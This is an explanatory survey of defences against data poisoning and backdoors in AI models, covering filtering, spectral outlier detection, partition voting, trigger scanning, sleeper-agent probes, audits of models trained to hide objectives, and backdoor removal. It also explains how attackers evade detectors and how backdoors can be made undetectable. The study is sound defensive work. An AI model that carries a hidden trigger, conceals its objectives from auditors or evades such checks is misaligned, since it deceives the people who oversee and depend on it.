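A signature on a model file can't show whether the publisher trained the model on poisoned data. To keep poisoned data out, developers can record where each item came from, remove duplicates and outliers, and filter or rewrite the rest. They can also limit how much any one record influences the model during training. Each of these measures stops some attacks, but *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) calls preventing poisoning in large language-model projects an open challenge.

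### Recording where data comes from

A provenance record lists who supplied an item, when the developer collected it and what anyone has done to it since. If the record includes a hash of the item, the developer can check later whether its contents have changed.

A provenance record is most useful after something has gone wrong. A lender that traced ten false defaults to one data supplier could remove everything from that supplier and retrain its model. Provenance can also reveal problems that nobody could find by reading the data, such as the number lists that passed on a preference for owls to a model trained on them.

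The provenance record for a web crawl may contain little more than an address and a date. Knowing that a page came from a Pravda site helps only if the developer already distrusts the site. A false comment planted on a respected website would have the same provenance as the article above it.

### Removing copies

Developers usually remove duplicates before training. A program can find exact copies by comparing file hashes, and near-copies by looking for long runs of shared words. Removing them should greatly reduce the influence of a network that posts the same story on 150 websites, although one copy will normally remain and translations may go undetected.

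It would do little against the 250 documents in the gibberish experiment, which shared a trigger but were otherwise mostly different from one another.

### Spectral signatures and the search for outliers

Another approach is to look for records that differ from the rest. Tran, Li and Mądry developed a well-known version for image classifiers in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018). They trained a network on the suspect data, then took all the images with one label, such as "bird", and recorded the network's internal representation of each image, a list of numbers. If some of the "birds" are really other objects with a trigger added, their representations tend to differ from the average in the same direction.

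To find that direction, they subtracted the average representation $\bar{R}$ from each image's representation $R(x_i)$ and calculated the direction $v$ in which the results varied most. Each image's outlier score is the square of its distance from the average along that direction:

$$\tau_i=\big((R(x_i)-\bar{R})\cdot v\big)^2$$

They removed the images with the highest scores from every class and trained a new network on the rest.

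Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. In one test, 250 poison images labelled as birds made the trigger work 74.2% of the time. The method missed 57 of them, but after retraining the trigger worked only 2.0% of the time, compared with 1.2% in a network trained on clean data. In most of the other tests they highlight, the method missed ten or fewer poison images.

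The method needs a trained network because raw pixels vary too much for poisoned images to stand out. The network amplifies the difference between poisoned and clean images, since the trigger strongly predicts the label.

However, the developer has to guess how much of the data is poisoned. Tran and colleagues removed one and a half times as many images from each class as they assumed an attacker had planted. If they assumed 250, they would remove 375 images from each of the ten classes, or 3,750 in all, to catch at most 250 poisoned images.

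Small amounts of poison are also harder to find. Tran and colleagues prove that the method can separate the two groups if the distance between their averages, $\mu_D$ for clean data and $\mu_W$ for poison, is large enough:

$$\|\mu_D-\mu_W\|^2\;\ge\;\frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the share of poison and $\sigma$ limits how widely each group varies in any direction. For the proof to guarantee that the method works, the groups' averages must be at least about 11 times $\sigma$ apart with 5% poison and 77 times $\sigma$ apart with 0.1%. The method may still work at shorter distances.

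An attacker can also avoid creating the separation. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), researchers planted 100 poison images among 800 and specified which class the detector should examine. The detector found none of the poison images in most tests and about half in one.

How well the method works also depends on its settings. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, tested it on models that summarise computer code. The usual settings were not the best in two thirds of the attack scenarios. In one scenario with 5% poisoned data, the attack still worked every time after screening with the usual settings, but only 4.29% of the time with better ones. A defender would have trouble choosing the better settings without already knowing about the attack.

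Le and colleagues also found that the share of poison removed poorly predicted whether the backdoor still worked. This makes sense if a backdoor needs a certain number of poison samples, because removing 80% of a large number can leave enough. Researchers still use spectral scores, sometimes as just one step in a longer procedure, as in *SCRUB-FL* (2026). The original method also compares records that share a label, but ordinary pretraining text has no labels.

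### When a trigger is an ordinary feature

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, explain why better settings can't fully solve the problem. They pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large image dataset, without changing any labels. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then made the classifier more likely to label it "cat". But a cat in a hat is a plausible picture, so there is no general basis for a detector to flag the hat as sabotage. Unmodified ImageNet also contains features that work like triggers. For example, adding a tennis ball to a picture can make a classifier label the whole picture "tennis ball".

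Every detector therefore relies on an assumption about what poison looks like, and an attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it. Khaddaj and colleagues prefer to assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. They define the strength of a feature $\phi$ as

$$s_\phi(k)=g_\phi(k+1)-g_\phi(k)$$

where $g_\phi(k)$ is how well a model does, on average, on examples with the feature after training on exactly $k$ of them. If one more example makes a big difference, the feature is strong. Their detector removes the examples that contain the strongest feature.

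Khaddaj and colleagues argue that if some natural feature is stronger than the planted trigger, it would make a better backdoor, so there is no reason for a detector to single out the planted one. That holds if the aim is to find the model's weaknesses, but a developer would still want to know about the sabotage. They give a rare dog breed as an example of a feature that a model learns quickly from a few pictures. A detector that treats the strongest feature as the trigger could remove such examples and make the model worse for people or subjects that already have little data.

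### Filtering 260 million documents

A filter checks each document separately and discards the suspicious ones. Suppose a developer has 260 million documents, 250 of which are poisoned. A very good filter might catch 99% of the poisoned documents and wrongly flag 0.1% of the clean ones. On average, it would still let two or three poisoned documents through, and it would discard about 260,000 clean ones.

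That is a good result for the developer, because even 100 poison documents failed to plant a backdoor in the gibberish experiment. But only about one in 1,050 flagged documents is poison, so a person checking a few hundred of them would probably conclude that the filter had caught no poison.

The table shows how many poison documents get through if the attacker plants more of them or writes them better. The loss of clean text is the same in each case.

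| Poison documents planted | Filter catches 99% | Filter catches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 2 or 3 | 125 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 5,000 |

An attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents to survive filtering has to plant 25,000 if the filter catches 99% of them, but only 500 if it catches half. The attacker therefore gains far more from writing less obvious poison than the filter's owner loses by discarding a few clean pages. In an earlier experiment that Le and colleagues cite, people recognised only 4.45% of the poisoned code samples. At that rate, about 239 of 250 poisoned documents would get through.

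These averages also assume that the filter makes its mistakes independently. If an attacker writes all 10,000 documents in the same style, the filter may catch nearly all of them or nearly none. An attacker with a copy of the filter could test each document first and plant only those that pass. This gives developers a reason to keep some filters secret, but secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check what the filters remove.

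It also matters which clean text the filter removes. Losing 0.1% of the data at random would hardly affect the model, but if most of the 260,000 documents were in one dialect or about one religion, the filter would itself bias the model.

General quality filters are no substitute for a filter that looks for poison, as Graf and colleagues' tests with planted comments showed.

### Rewriting the data before training

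A developer can have a language model rewrite each document instead of deciding whether to keep it, in the hope of preserving the useful content while removing the trigger or harmful instruction. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (Halloran and Bhatt, 2026) tested this on fine-tuning data. For each training sample, a program finds the three most similar texts in a collection of harmless ones and gives them to the rewriting model as examples of safe wording, along with an instruction to remove any malicious content. The developer then trains only on the rewritten samples.

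They planted five kinds of backdoor in four open-weight models with about 1 to 8 billion parameters. An attack counted as successful if the model did not refuse a harmful request that contained the trigger. The table compares their method with the same rewriting done without the examples, and with two other defences. CROW changes the training process to make the model's layers respond more consistently, and CleanGen checks for suspicious tokens as the trained model generates text. The times are for one attack on the largest model and cover rewriting, training and testing.

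| Defence | Average attack success | Total time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6% | 4.7 |
| Rewriting with examples | 30.7% | 6.5 |
| Rewriting without examples | 40.2% | 5.3 |
| CleanGen | 49.0% | 33.7 |
| CROW | 68.6% | 9.2 |

Rewriting with examples gave the best average result, but the backdoors still worked almost a third of the time. Half of the 800 training samples in each test were poisoned, which is far more than most attackers could plant, so the method might do better against a realistic attack.

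Halloran and Bhatt also prove that adding harmless examples makes a harmless rewrite more likely. But they assume that the examples affect the output only by increasing the rewriter's tendency to produce harmless text, which is close to assuming the conclusion. The proof also doesn't establish how large the improvement will be. The measured difference between 40.2% and 30.7% is better evidence.

The method also reduced the harm from poisoned data that had no trigger. In this test, 2% of the 5,000 training samples were harmful. Training on the original data raised the share of harmful requests that the largest model complied with from 2.1% to 72.0%, while training on the rewritten data raised it to only 33.4%.

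To test whether rewriting lowers quality, the researchers rewrote a clean dataset and compared models trained on the two versions. One model's average score across seven standard tests stayed practically the same, and the others' rose by up to 1.5 percentage points. These tests would not show whether the rewriting had removed unusual facts or made different people's writing sound alike.

Rewriting the data added 38.5% to the computation in the timed test, but the program rewrote the data only once, while the model trained on it five times. Pretraining often uses most documents only once or a few times. If the model had trained on the data once, the rewriting would probably have taken longer than the training.

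Rewriting also requires developers to trust the model that does it. Halloran and Bhatt used an "abliterated" model from Hugging Face, which doesn't refuse requests. That makes it a sensible choice for processing harmful text, but a developer worried about tampering would have to check that model too. The model can also add its own errors and biases to every document it rewrites.

The method works best when the poison looks harmful. A rewriter can easily recognise instructions for a crime, but a false claim about a drug's dose may look like any other medical sentence. The rewriter would need to check the claim against a reference, such as the medical knowledge graph. Graf and colleagues' test of rewriting web text showed the same weakness.

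### Limiting the influence of each record

If some poison gets through, the training method can still limit what it does. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* recommends differential privacy, which was designed to stop models from revealing individual training records. In the usual version, the training program caps how far each record can push the weights and adds random noise. In its simplest form, the guarantee for two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in $k$ records is:

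$$P(\text{outcome}\mid D')\;\le\;e^{k\alpha}\,P(\text{outcome}\mid D)$$

A smaller $\alpha$ means more noise and a stronger guarantee. With $\alpha=1$, one poison record can make a bad outcome at most 2.7 times as likely. With ten records, that limit rises to about 22,000 times, so the guarantee is useless unless the outcome was extremely rare to begin with. To keep the limit at 2.7 times for 250 records, the developer would need an $\alpha$ of 0.004, and the noise would probably ruin the model. Differential privacy may work better in practice than this worst case, but it does not offer a useful guarantee against hundreds of poison records.

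### Fifty models and a vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, get a stronger guarantee by training many models on separate parts of the data. Suppose a developer divides the training images among 50 models. Each model classifies a new image, and the class with the most votes wins. Each poisoned image goes to only one model, so it can change at most one vote.

If 38 models vote "cat" and 12 vote "dog", an attacker with 12 poison images can at worst turn 12 of the cat votes into dog votes. "Cat" still wins by 26 to 24. A thirteenth image could produce a tie. In general, if the winning class has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up $n_2$, the result is safe from any $k$ poison samples as long as

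$$n_1-n_2\;\ge\;2k+1$$

The developer does not need to know which images are poisoned, how the attack works or whether there is a trigger. But adding one image must not affect more than one model. Levine and Feizi therefore assign each image to a model using a number calculated from the image's own contents, so that a new image doesn't move the others to different models. Altering an existing image counts as two changes, because it removes the old version from one model's data and may add the new version to another's. The 38 to 12 vote is therefore safe from up to 12 added images or six altered ones.

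Splitting the data among many models lowers accuracy because each model trains on only a small part of it. On CIFAR-10, 50 models trained on about 1,000 images each were right 70.16% of the time, while Tran and colleagues' ordinary networks, which had a different design, reached about 92%. With the 50 models, adding or removing up to nine training images was guaranteed not to change the result for at least half of the test images. With 250 models, accuracy fell to 55.65% and the typical guarantee fell to five images, because models trained on so little data often made different predictions.

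The method works much better if only the labels might be false. All the models can then learn general features from all the images, and only the labels have to be divided among them. With 1,000 models, accuracy was 89.02%, and at least half of the test images were safe from 392 false labels. A company that collects its own photographs but pays outsiders to label them could use this version.

Other defenses may not tolerate much more poison than voting does. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that if a model needs at least $n$ clean examples to learn a task, no method can tolerate more than roughly $N/n$ poison samples in a dataset of $N$. Voting comes within a constant factor of this limit, according to the paper, if it uses the training method that needs the fewest examples. If the conjecture is right, tasks that require a lot of data are hard to protect with any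 defense. Khaddaj and colleagues point out that image models depend on many features that appear in only a few examples, and that splitting the data makes these features harder to learn.

### Why voting is impractical for language models

To guarantee that 250 poison documents could not change an answer, a developer would need at least 501 models that all agreed on it. If the developer divided 260 million documents among them, each would learn from about 520,000, or 0.2% of the text. Every answer would also take 501 times as much computation as an answer from one model of the same size.

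Text is also harder to vote on than labels. Two good models rarely write the same paragraph, so the models have to vote on one token at a time. If poisoned data changes an early token, all the later votes are on how to continue a different sentence.

In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) distinguish two guarantees against poisoned training data. "Stability" means that the poison can't change any token of the answer. "Validity" means that it can't produce a particular harmful answer, even if it changes some of the wording. Validity is easier to guarantee because the attacker has to win enough votes for one specific result.

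They tested it on an agent that has to choose the right software tool for a task. They divided 50,000 training examples among 500 copies of a model with 1 billion parameters and fine-tuned each copy on 100 examples. Together, the copies chose the right tool 67% of the time, up from 40% without fine-tuning. For the typical request, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples to make the agent choose a wrong tool.

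An answer took 150 seconds on one graphics processor instead of 0.3. Running all the copies at once would remove the delay but require far more hardware. When Ghitu and Wicker fine-tuned only the last three layers, the copies could share the rest of the computation and answered about six times as fast. With this change, accuracy fell to 54% and the typical guarantee fell to 163 examples.

The results for ordinary conversation were weaker. With 20 models and the standard vote, only about the first six tokens of an answer were safe from a single poisoned example.

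In practice, splitting the data may protect a model much better than is guaranteed. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the examples in a dataset of human preferences to make models bring up a chosen company, person or topic. This is far more than 20 models are guaranteed to withstand, but voting reduced the attack's success rate in all 24 comparisons, in one case from 48.9% to 5.7%. The guarantee assumes that one poisoned example is enough to take over a model. Real attacks usually need many, and each of the 20 models was trained on only a twentieth of them.

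Neither the guarantee nor these tests cover pretraining. All the copies start from the same pretrained weights, so a backdoor in those weights would be in every copy and could determine every copy's vote. Ghitu and Wicker also describe backdoors with triggers as an open problem for this kind of guarantee.

### What official rules require

In 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners in the US and abroad published guidance on AI data security. ExecutiveGov, a news site about US government contracting, reports that the guidance recommends checking where data comes from when collecting it and using quality controls. The guidance is for federal agencies, operators of critical infrastructure and private companies, but it is not legally binding.

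Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act, which is binding, applies to high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants. Providers of these systems must have suitable procedures for managing training data, covering its origin, collection and preparation. They must also look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take steps to prevent them. The data must be representative enough for the system's purpose and, as far as possible, free of errors.

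Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be suitably accurate, robust and secure. It names data poisoning and model poisoning, and requires measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to them. The requirement covers attacks through pretrained components, so a company that builds a hiring tool on a downloaded model has to consider whether that model has been poisoned.

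These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them shortly before then. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as lending and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

Neither Article 10 nor Article 15 sets a maximum number of poison samples or a minimum catch rate for filters. A lender could therefore document its data sources, run a reasonable filter and comply with the law while its records still contained some false defaults. An ordinary chatbot is not automatically a high-risk system, so the two articles would not cover most of the conversations in which people might encounter planted propaganda.

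## Testing a finished model for planted faults

If poisoned data gets past a developer's filters, or someone alters the weights later, tests of the finished model may still reveal the fault. Ordinary tests often miss a backdoor because the model answers normally without the trigger, as the Lazarus edits showed.

It isn't feasible to try every possible trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) note in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that modern language models often have vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens. Researchers often experiment with a backdoor whose trigger is five tokens long. With 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²² sequences of that length, and trying them all at a million a second would take about a billion years. The trigger can also be a topic or the length of a conversation, which a list of short phrases would not cover.

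### Paired tests for bias without a trigger

A bias that needs no trigger is easier to find because it affects answers to ordinary requests. The tester writes pairs of prompts that differ in one detail, such as the name on a loan application or the country in a question about a border dispute, and compares the answers.

The tester needs many different requests, because any single one may have quirks. Some pairs of requests should differ only in a detail that ought not to matter, such as two names from the same group, to show how much the answers vary anyway. CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1 lacked a good control of this kind. Whoever scores the answers should not know which version of the prompt produced them. The analysis also has to correct for the number of groups or phrases compared.

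Suppose a tester sends a model 500 loan applications, each once with a name from group A and once with a name from group B. The model approves both versions of 300 applications and refuses both versions of 140. Of the other 60, it approves only the group A version in 42 cases and only the group B version in 18. Without a bias, those 60 should split about evenly. If $b$ and $c$ are the two counts, the usual test gives:

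$$z=\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}=\frac{42-18}{\sqrt{60}}\approx3.1$$

A split this uneven would occur by chance about twice in a thousand tests. The approval rates are 68.4% for group A and 63.6% for group B. If the tester had found the same rates with two unrelated sets of 500 applications, $z$ would be only about 1.6, and the gap could easily be due to chance. Pairing makes the test more sensitive because the two applicants in each pair differ only in their group.

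A paired test finds only the biases that the tester thinks to look for. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained a model to give researchers at Anthropic only positive feedback and to treat everyone else normally. A test that varied the user's employer would expose this, but an AI agent that investigated the model by chatting with it rarely found the bias.

### Reconstructing the trigger

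A tester who has the weights can try to calculate a trigger instead of guessing it. Neural Cleanse, a method for image classifiers that Bolun Wang and others published in 2019, looks for the smallest patch that makes the classifier give every image the same label $y$:

$$\min_{m,\,p}\;\sum_{x}\ell\big(f((1-m)\,x+m\,p),\;y\big)+\lambda\,\|m\|_1$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $x$ a clean image, $p$ the patch's pattern and $m$ a mask that determines which pixels the patch covers. The first term is the classifier's loss for the label $y$, and the second penalises large patches. The tester repeats the search for every label. It usually takes a large patch to make a clean classifier label every picture "bird". If "bird" is the target of a backdoor, a small patch is enough, so a label with an unusually small patch is suspicious.

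This works for a classifier with ten labels, but a language model can write any sequence of tokens, so there is no short list of outputs to check. Detectors may also be less reliable than their scores suggest. Yan, Mo and colleagues write in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* that existing methods do well on standard benchmarks, but that it is unclear whether they can reliably find backdoors outside those benchmarks.

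Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft narrow the search by extracting likely triggers from the model itself. Language models memorise some of their training data, and the team found that backdoored models reproduced poison samples more closely than clean samples. Their scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue the text, using 510 settings for how the model chooses tokens. The scanner then collects strings of characters that recur in the outputs and splits them into candidate triggers.

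Next, the scanner places each candidate $x$ before a few ordinary prompts $p$ and calculates a score, which in simplified form is:

$$L(x)=\operatorname*{average}_{p}\big[\gamma A(x,p)+\delta H(x,p)+\zeta D(x,p)\big]$$

$A$ measures how much the model draws on the candidate when it processes the rest of the prompt, $H$ measures how uncertain the model is about what to write, and $D$ measures how probable its usual answer remains. The constants $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ weight these three terms. A real trigger should lower $A$, $H$ and $D$, because the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt, becomes more certain of its output and is less likely to give its usual answer. The scanner then tries the ten candidates with the lowest scores on more prompts, and flags the model if any of them changes its answers enough.

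The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that made them write a fixed sentence, and five of six that wrote insecure code after a trigger. It often didn't need the exact trigger, because part of the trigger activated many of the backdoors. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21%, at 95% confidence. A rate that high would be a serious problem on a site with thousands of models.

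Bullwinkel and colleagues say their method assumes no knowledge of the planted behaviour. This is true of the search, but in the last step the tester has to decide what kind of change to measure. For insecure code, the team used a program that scans for known security flaws. A tester who measured only security flaws would miss a backdoor that made the model give false medical advice.

The scanner also depends on the model having memorised the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test of this premise on a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive messages about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 sampled outputs had anything to do with the backdoor, and it would not have activated it. An edit like Lazarus might leave even less to extract, since the attacker does not train the model on poison samples.

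### Reading the model's internal activity

A backdoored model's internal activity may change when the trigger appears, even if the tester doesn't know what the trigger is. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* describes a simple detector based on this idea, called a linear probe. The researchers gave a backdoored model a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", followed once by "yes" and once by "no". The difference between the model's internal activity in the two cases gives a direction $d$. For any later input with internal activity $a$, the probe calculates:

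$$s=d\cdot a$$

A high probe score suggests that the model is about to carry out the planted behaviour. The probes had an AUROC above 99%, which means that a random input with the trigger would score higher than a random input without it more than 99% of the time. The researchers built the probes without using any information about the trigger or the harmful behaviour.

A probe can't show that a model is free of planted faults before use, because it has nothing to detect until the trigger appears. It is better suited to monitoring a model in operation, where it could stop an agent from running a harmful command. Triggers would be rare, however, so most of the probe's alarms could be false, as with a filter that looks for a few poison documents.

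The probe's direction also may not cause the behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, says that probing is useful for detection but can't support causal claims. *LLM Forensics* (2026) gives an example from models that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features identified prompts with the trigger almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the change of language. Disabling other features did suppress the change. Someone who wants to remove a backdoor therefore can't assume that a good detector has found the right part of the model to change.

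### Comparing a model with a trusted original

Comparing a model's weights with those of the original model can expose an edit like Lazarus, but a backdoor planted by fine-tuning is harder to tell apart from legitimate changes.

*LoRA-Patch* (2026) compares the effects of weight changes instead of their size. It examines adapters, the added weights from LoRA fine-tuning, which people often share separately from the main model. In tests on Llama-3.1-8B, five backdoored adapters moved the direction in the model's internal activity linked to refusing requests much further from the original than a clean adapter did.

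The comparison doesn't require knowing the trigger, but one clean adapter is too few to show how much harmless adapters vary. An adapter openly trained to stop refusing requests would probably also move the direction a long way. Comparing a model with its original also can't reveal a fault that the original already had.

### Teams and agents that search for hidden behaviour

A more general approach is to have investigators examine the model with every tool available. Samuel Marks and colleagues tested how well this works in 2025. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), one group trained a language model to exploit known errors in its reward model, the program that scores a model's answers during training. The group also trained it not to disclose this objective. Other teams, who had not been told the objective, then tried to find it with behavioural tests,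 tools for examining the model's internals and analysis of its training data.

Three of the four teams succeeded, relying heavily on samples of the training data. The fourth team, which had no access to the data, failed. One failure doesn't prove that the missing data was the cause, because that team may also have been less skilled or less lucky. But most companies that download an open-weight model also lack its training data.

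Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent so they could repeat the audit many times. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They used two training methods to create each behaviour and two more to teach the models not to admit to it, with one model for each combination, or 56 models. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An audit counted as successful if any guess was right.

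The table shows success rates with ordinary chat alone and with one additional tool. In the three most successful methods, a second language model wrote varied prompts for the agent.

| Additional tool | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Having the model write a user's messages | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's answer for it | 51.6% |
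| Reading summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Adjusting internal activity to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

Some tools made the agent perform worse. When the researchers adjusted a model to be more honest, it often reported faults it did not have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

The most successful tools partly made up for the missing training data. When the agent had models write users' messages, the model that favoured Anthropic researchers wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then ran a paired test comparing how the model treated people from different AI companies, and found the bias in 29 of 32 attempts on two versions of the model.

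The success rate also depended on how the researchers had trained the model. It averaged 51.3% across tools for models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against admitting to it. The average fell to 22.2% for models that had learned from sample conversations and had the stronger training, and for these models no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A malicious developer could choose the training methods that make a model harder to audit.

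These figures are hard to apply to a real audit. Every model in the set had a planted behaviour, so the experiment didn't measure how often the agent would report one in a clean model. Allowing ten guesses is also generous. However, Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a more capable agent might find more of the planted behaviours.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Some backdoors may be impossible to detect in practice, however good the tests become. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves this for certain classifiers, under standard cryptographic assumptions. In its example, a bank hires a company to train a loan classifier. The classifier does well on the bank's test data, but the company can tell any customer how to change a few digits of the requested amount so that the classifier approves the loan.

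Goldwasser and colleagues' first construction uses digital signatures, the same technique that lets users verify a model file. The company builds a signature check into the classifier $h$:

$$\tilde h(x)=\begin{cases}\text{the answer the company wants} & \text{if } x \text{ contains a valid signature}\\ h(x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If signatures are as hard to forge without the company's private key as cryptographers believe, no efficient test that only sends inputs and reads the answers can find even one input on which the two classifiers differ. A test is efficient if its computing time doesn't grow unmanageably as the problem gets larger. The method works on any classifier, but the proof doesn't cover a bank that can examine the weights, because the bank might see the signature check there.

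A second construction stays hidden even from someone who has the weights and the training data. It applies to a simpler kind of model, in which random numbers drawn at the start of training define the features, and the rest of training determines how to combine them. The company uses the correct algorithm and data but hides a pattern in the random numbers. Telling these numbers apart from truly random ones would require solving a mathematical problem about lattices, or regular grids of points, that cryptographers believe is too hard. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for small neural networks with one hidden layer, but not for modern language models.

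These proofs are about a dishonest trainer, and an outsider who can only plant data has less control. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) shows that if the attacker's rule for what counts as a trigger reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned examples, a defender can work out any rule the model can learn. A defender with as many labelled examples as the model needed could train another model to learn the rule. In Kaneko's experiments on four language models, every effective backdoor was recoverable.

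But a tester who has never seen the trigger has no such examples. Kaneko acknowledges this and says the examples might come from an investigation after an incident. The result is therefore more useful for blocking a known backdoor than for finding an unknown one.

A customer can still reduce the risk without detecting a planted fault. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest requiring the trainer to prove that it ran the agreed algorithm using random numbers supplied by the customer or generated by several independent parties. This would take the trainer much more computation than ordinary training, and it would not help a customer who relies on the trainer to design the algorithm.

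The customer can also add random noise to each input and combine the classifier's answers to several noisy copies. The noise can drown out the small change that activates the backdoor, but the customer has to know how large that change might be. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can plan for a larger change, and too much noise would make the classifier useless for honest applicants.

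### Removing a backdoor from a finished model

The most obvious way to remove a backdoor without finding it is to train the model further on clean data, but this had mixed results in experiments by Souly and colleagues. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that their signature backdoor can withstand such training. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) notes that some planted behaviours have also survived safety training.

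Researchers have therefore looked for more direct methods. *Lethe* (2025) trains a separate model on a small amount of clean data and merges it with the suspect model to dilute the backdoor. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) edits the weights but assumes the defender already knows the trigger. *Plato's Form* (2026) compares pairs of clean and backdoored models to learn what backdoors have in common, then suppresses the matching part of the suspect model.

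*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) plants a second backdoor, with a trigger the defender chooses, and then trains the model to ignore that trigger. Backdoors for the same task can cause very similar internal changes even when their triggers differ, so removing the defender's backdoor may also suppress the attacker's. This depends on the two being similar enough, which a defender who knows nothing about the attacker's backdoor can't check in advance.

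The Russian news article *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* (Antipov, November 2026) described new methods that cut attack success from nearly 100% to 10% or less in some tests. In one method, used during training, the developer adds several specialised blocks to the model, steers the malicious behaviour into one of them and switches that block off before release. This method doesn't help someone who has downloaded a finished model.

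Another method comes from *Purifying generative LLMs from backdoors without prior knowledge or clean reference* (2026) by Jianwei Li and Jung-Eun Kim. They make several copies of the suspect model, plant a different backdoor in each and look for internal components that all the backdoors affect. They suppress these components, then train the model briefly on ordinary tasks to restore its quality.

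Li and Kim also developed the method for adapters that Antipov describes, which removes the directions through which a backdoor acts. Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, tested this method and several related ones. In the simplest version, the defender adds short phrases to ordinary prompts and finds the direction $u$ in which the output of each part of the adapter changes most. If $B$ is the grid of weights that produces this output, the defender replaces it with:

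$$B'=(I-uu^{\top})\,B$$

The defence subtracts everything the adapter contributes along the direction $u$ and leaves the rest unchanged. It reduced attack success from 60.4% to zero in under five seconds. The defender didn't need to know the trigger, since harmless phrases such as "thank you" gave nearly the same direction. Fu and Gao explain that the adapter's output could vary in only eight directions, one of which dominated. In a model where the backdoor was spread over several directions, removing one was not enough.

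They then trained the cleaned adapters on five poisoned examples. After one pass, the backdoor worked again in 91.7% to 97.2% of tests on adapters cleaned with Li and Kim's method. Fu and Gao conclude that the method had suppressed the backdoor but not erased it. With their own method, which removes more directions and adds some from a clean adapter, attack success stayed at or near zero after one pass but rose to about 43% after two.

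This is good evidence that some of the backdoor remains in the weights, but what remains may add little danger. The same five examples planted the backdoor in a completely clean model after two passes, so an attacker who can add poisoned examples to a company's fine-tuning data would gain little from the remains of an old backdoor.
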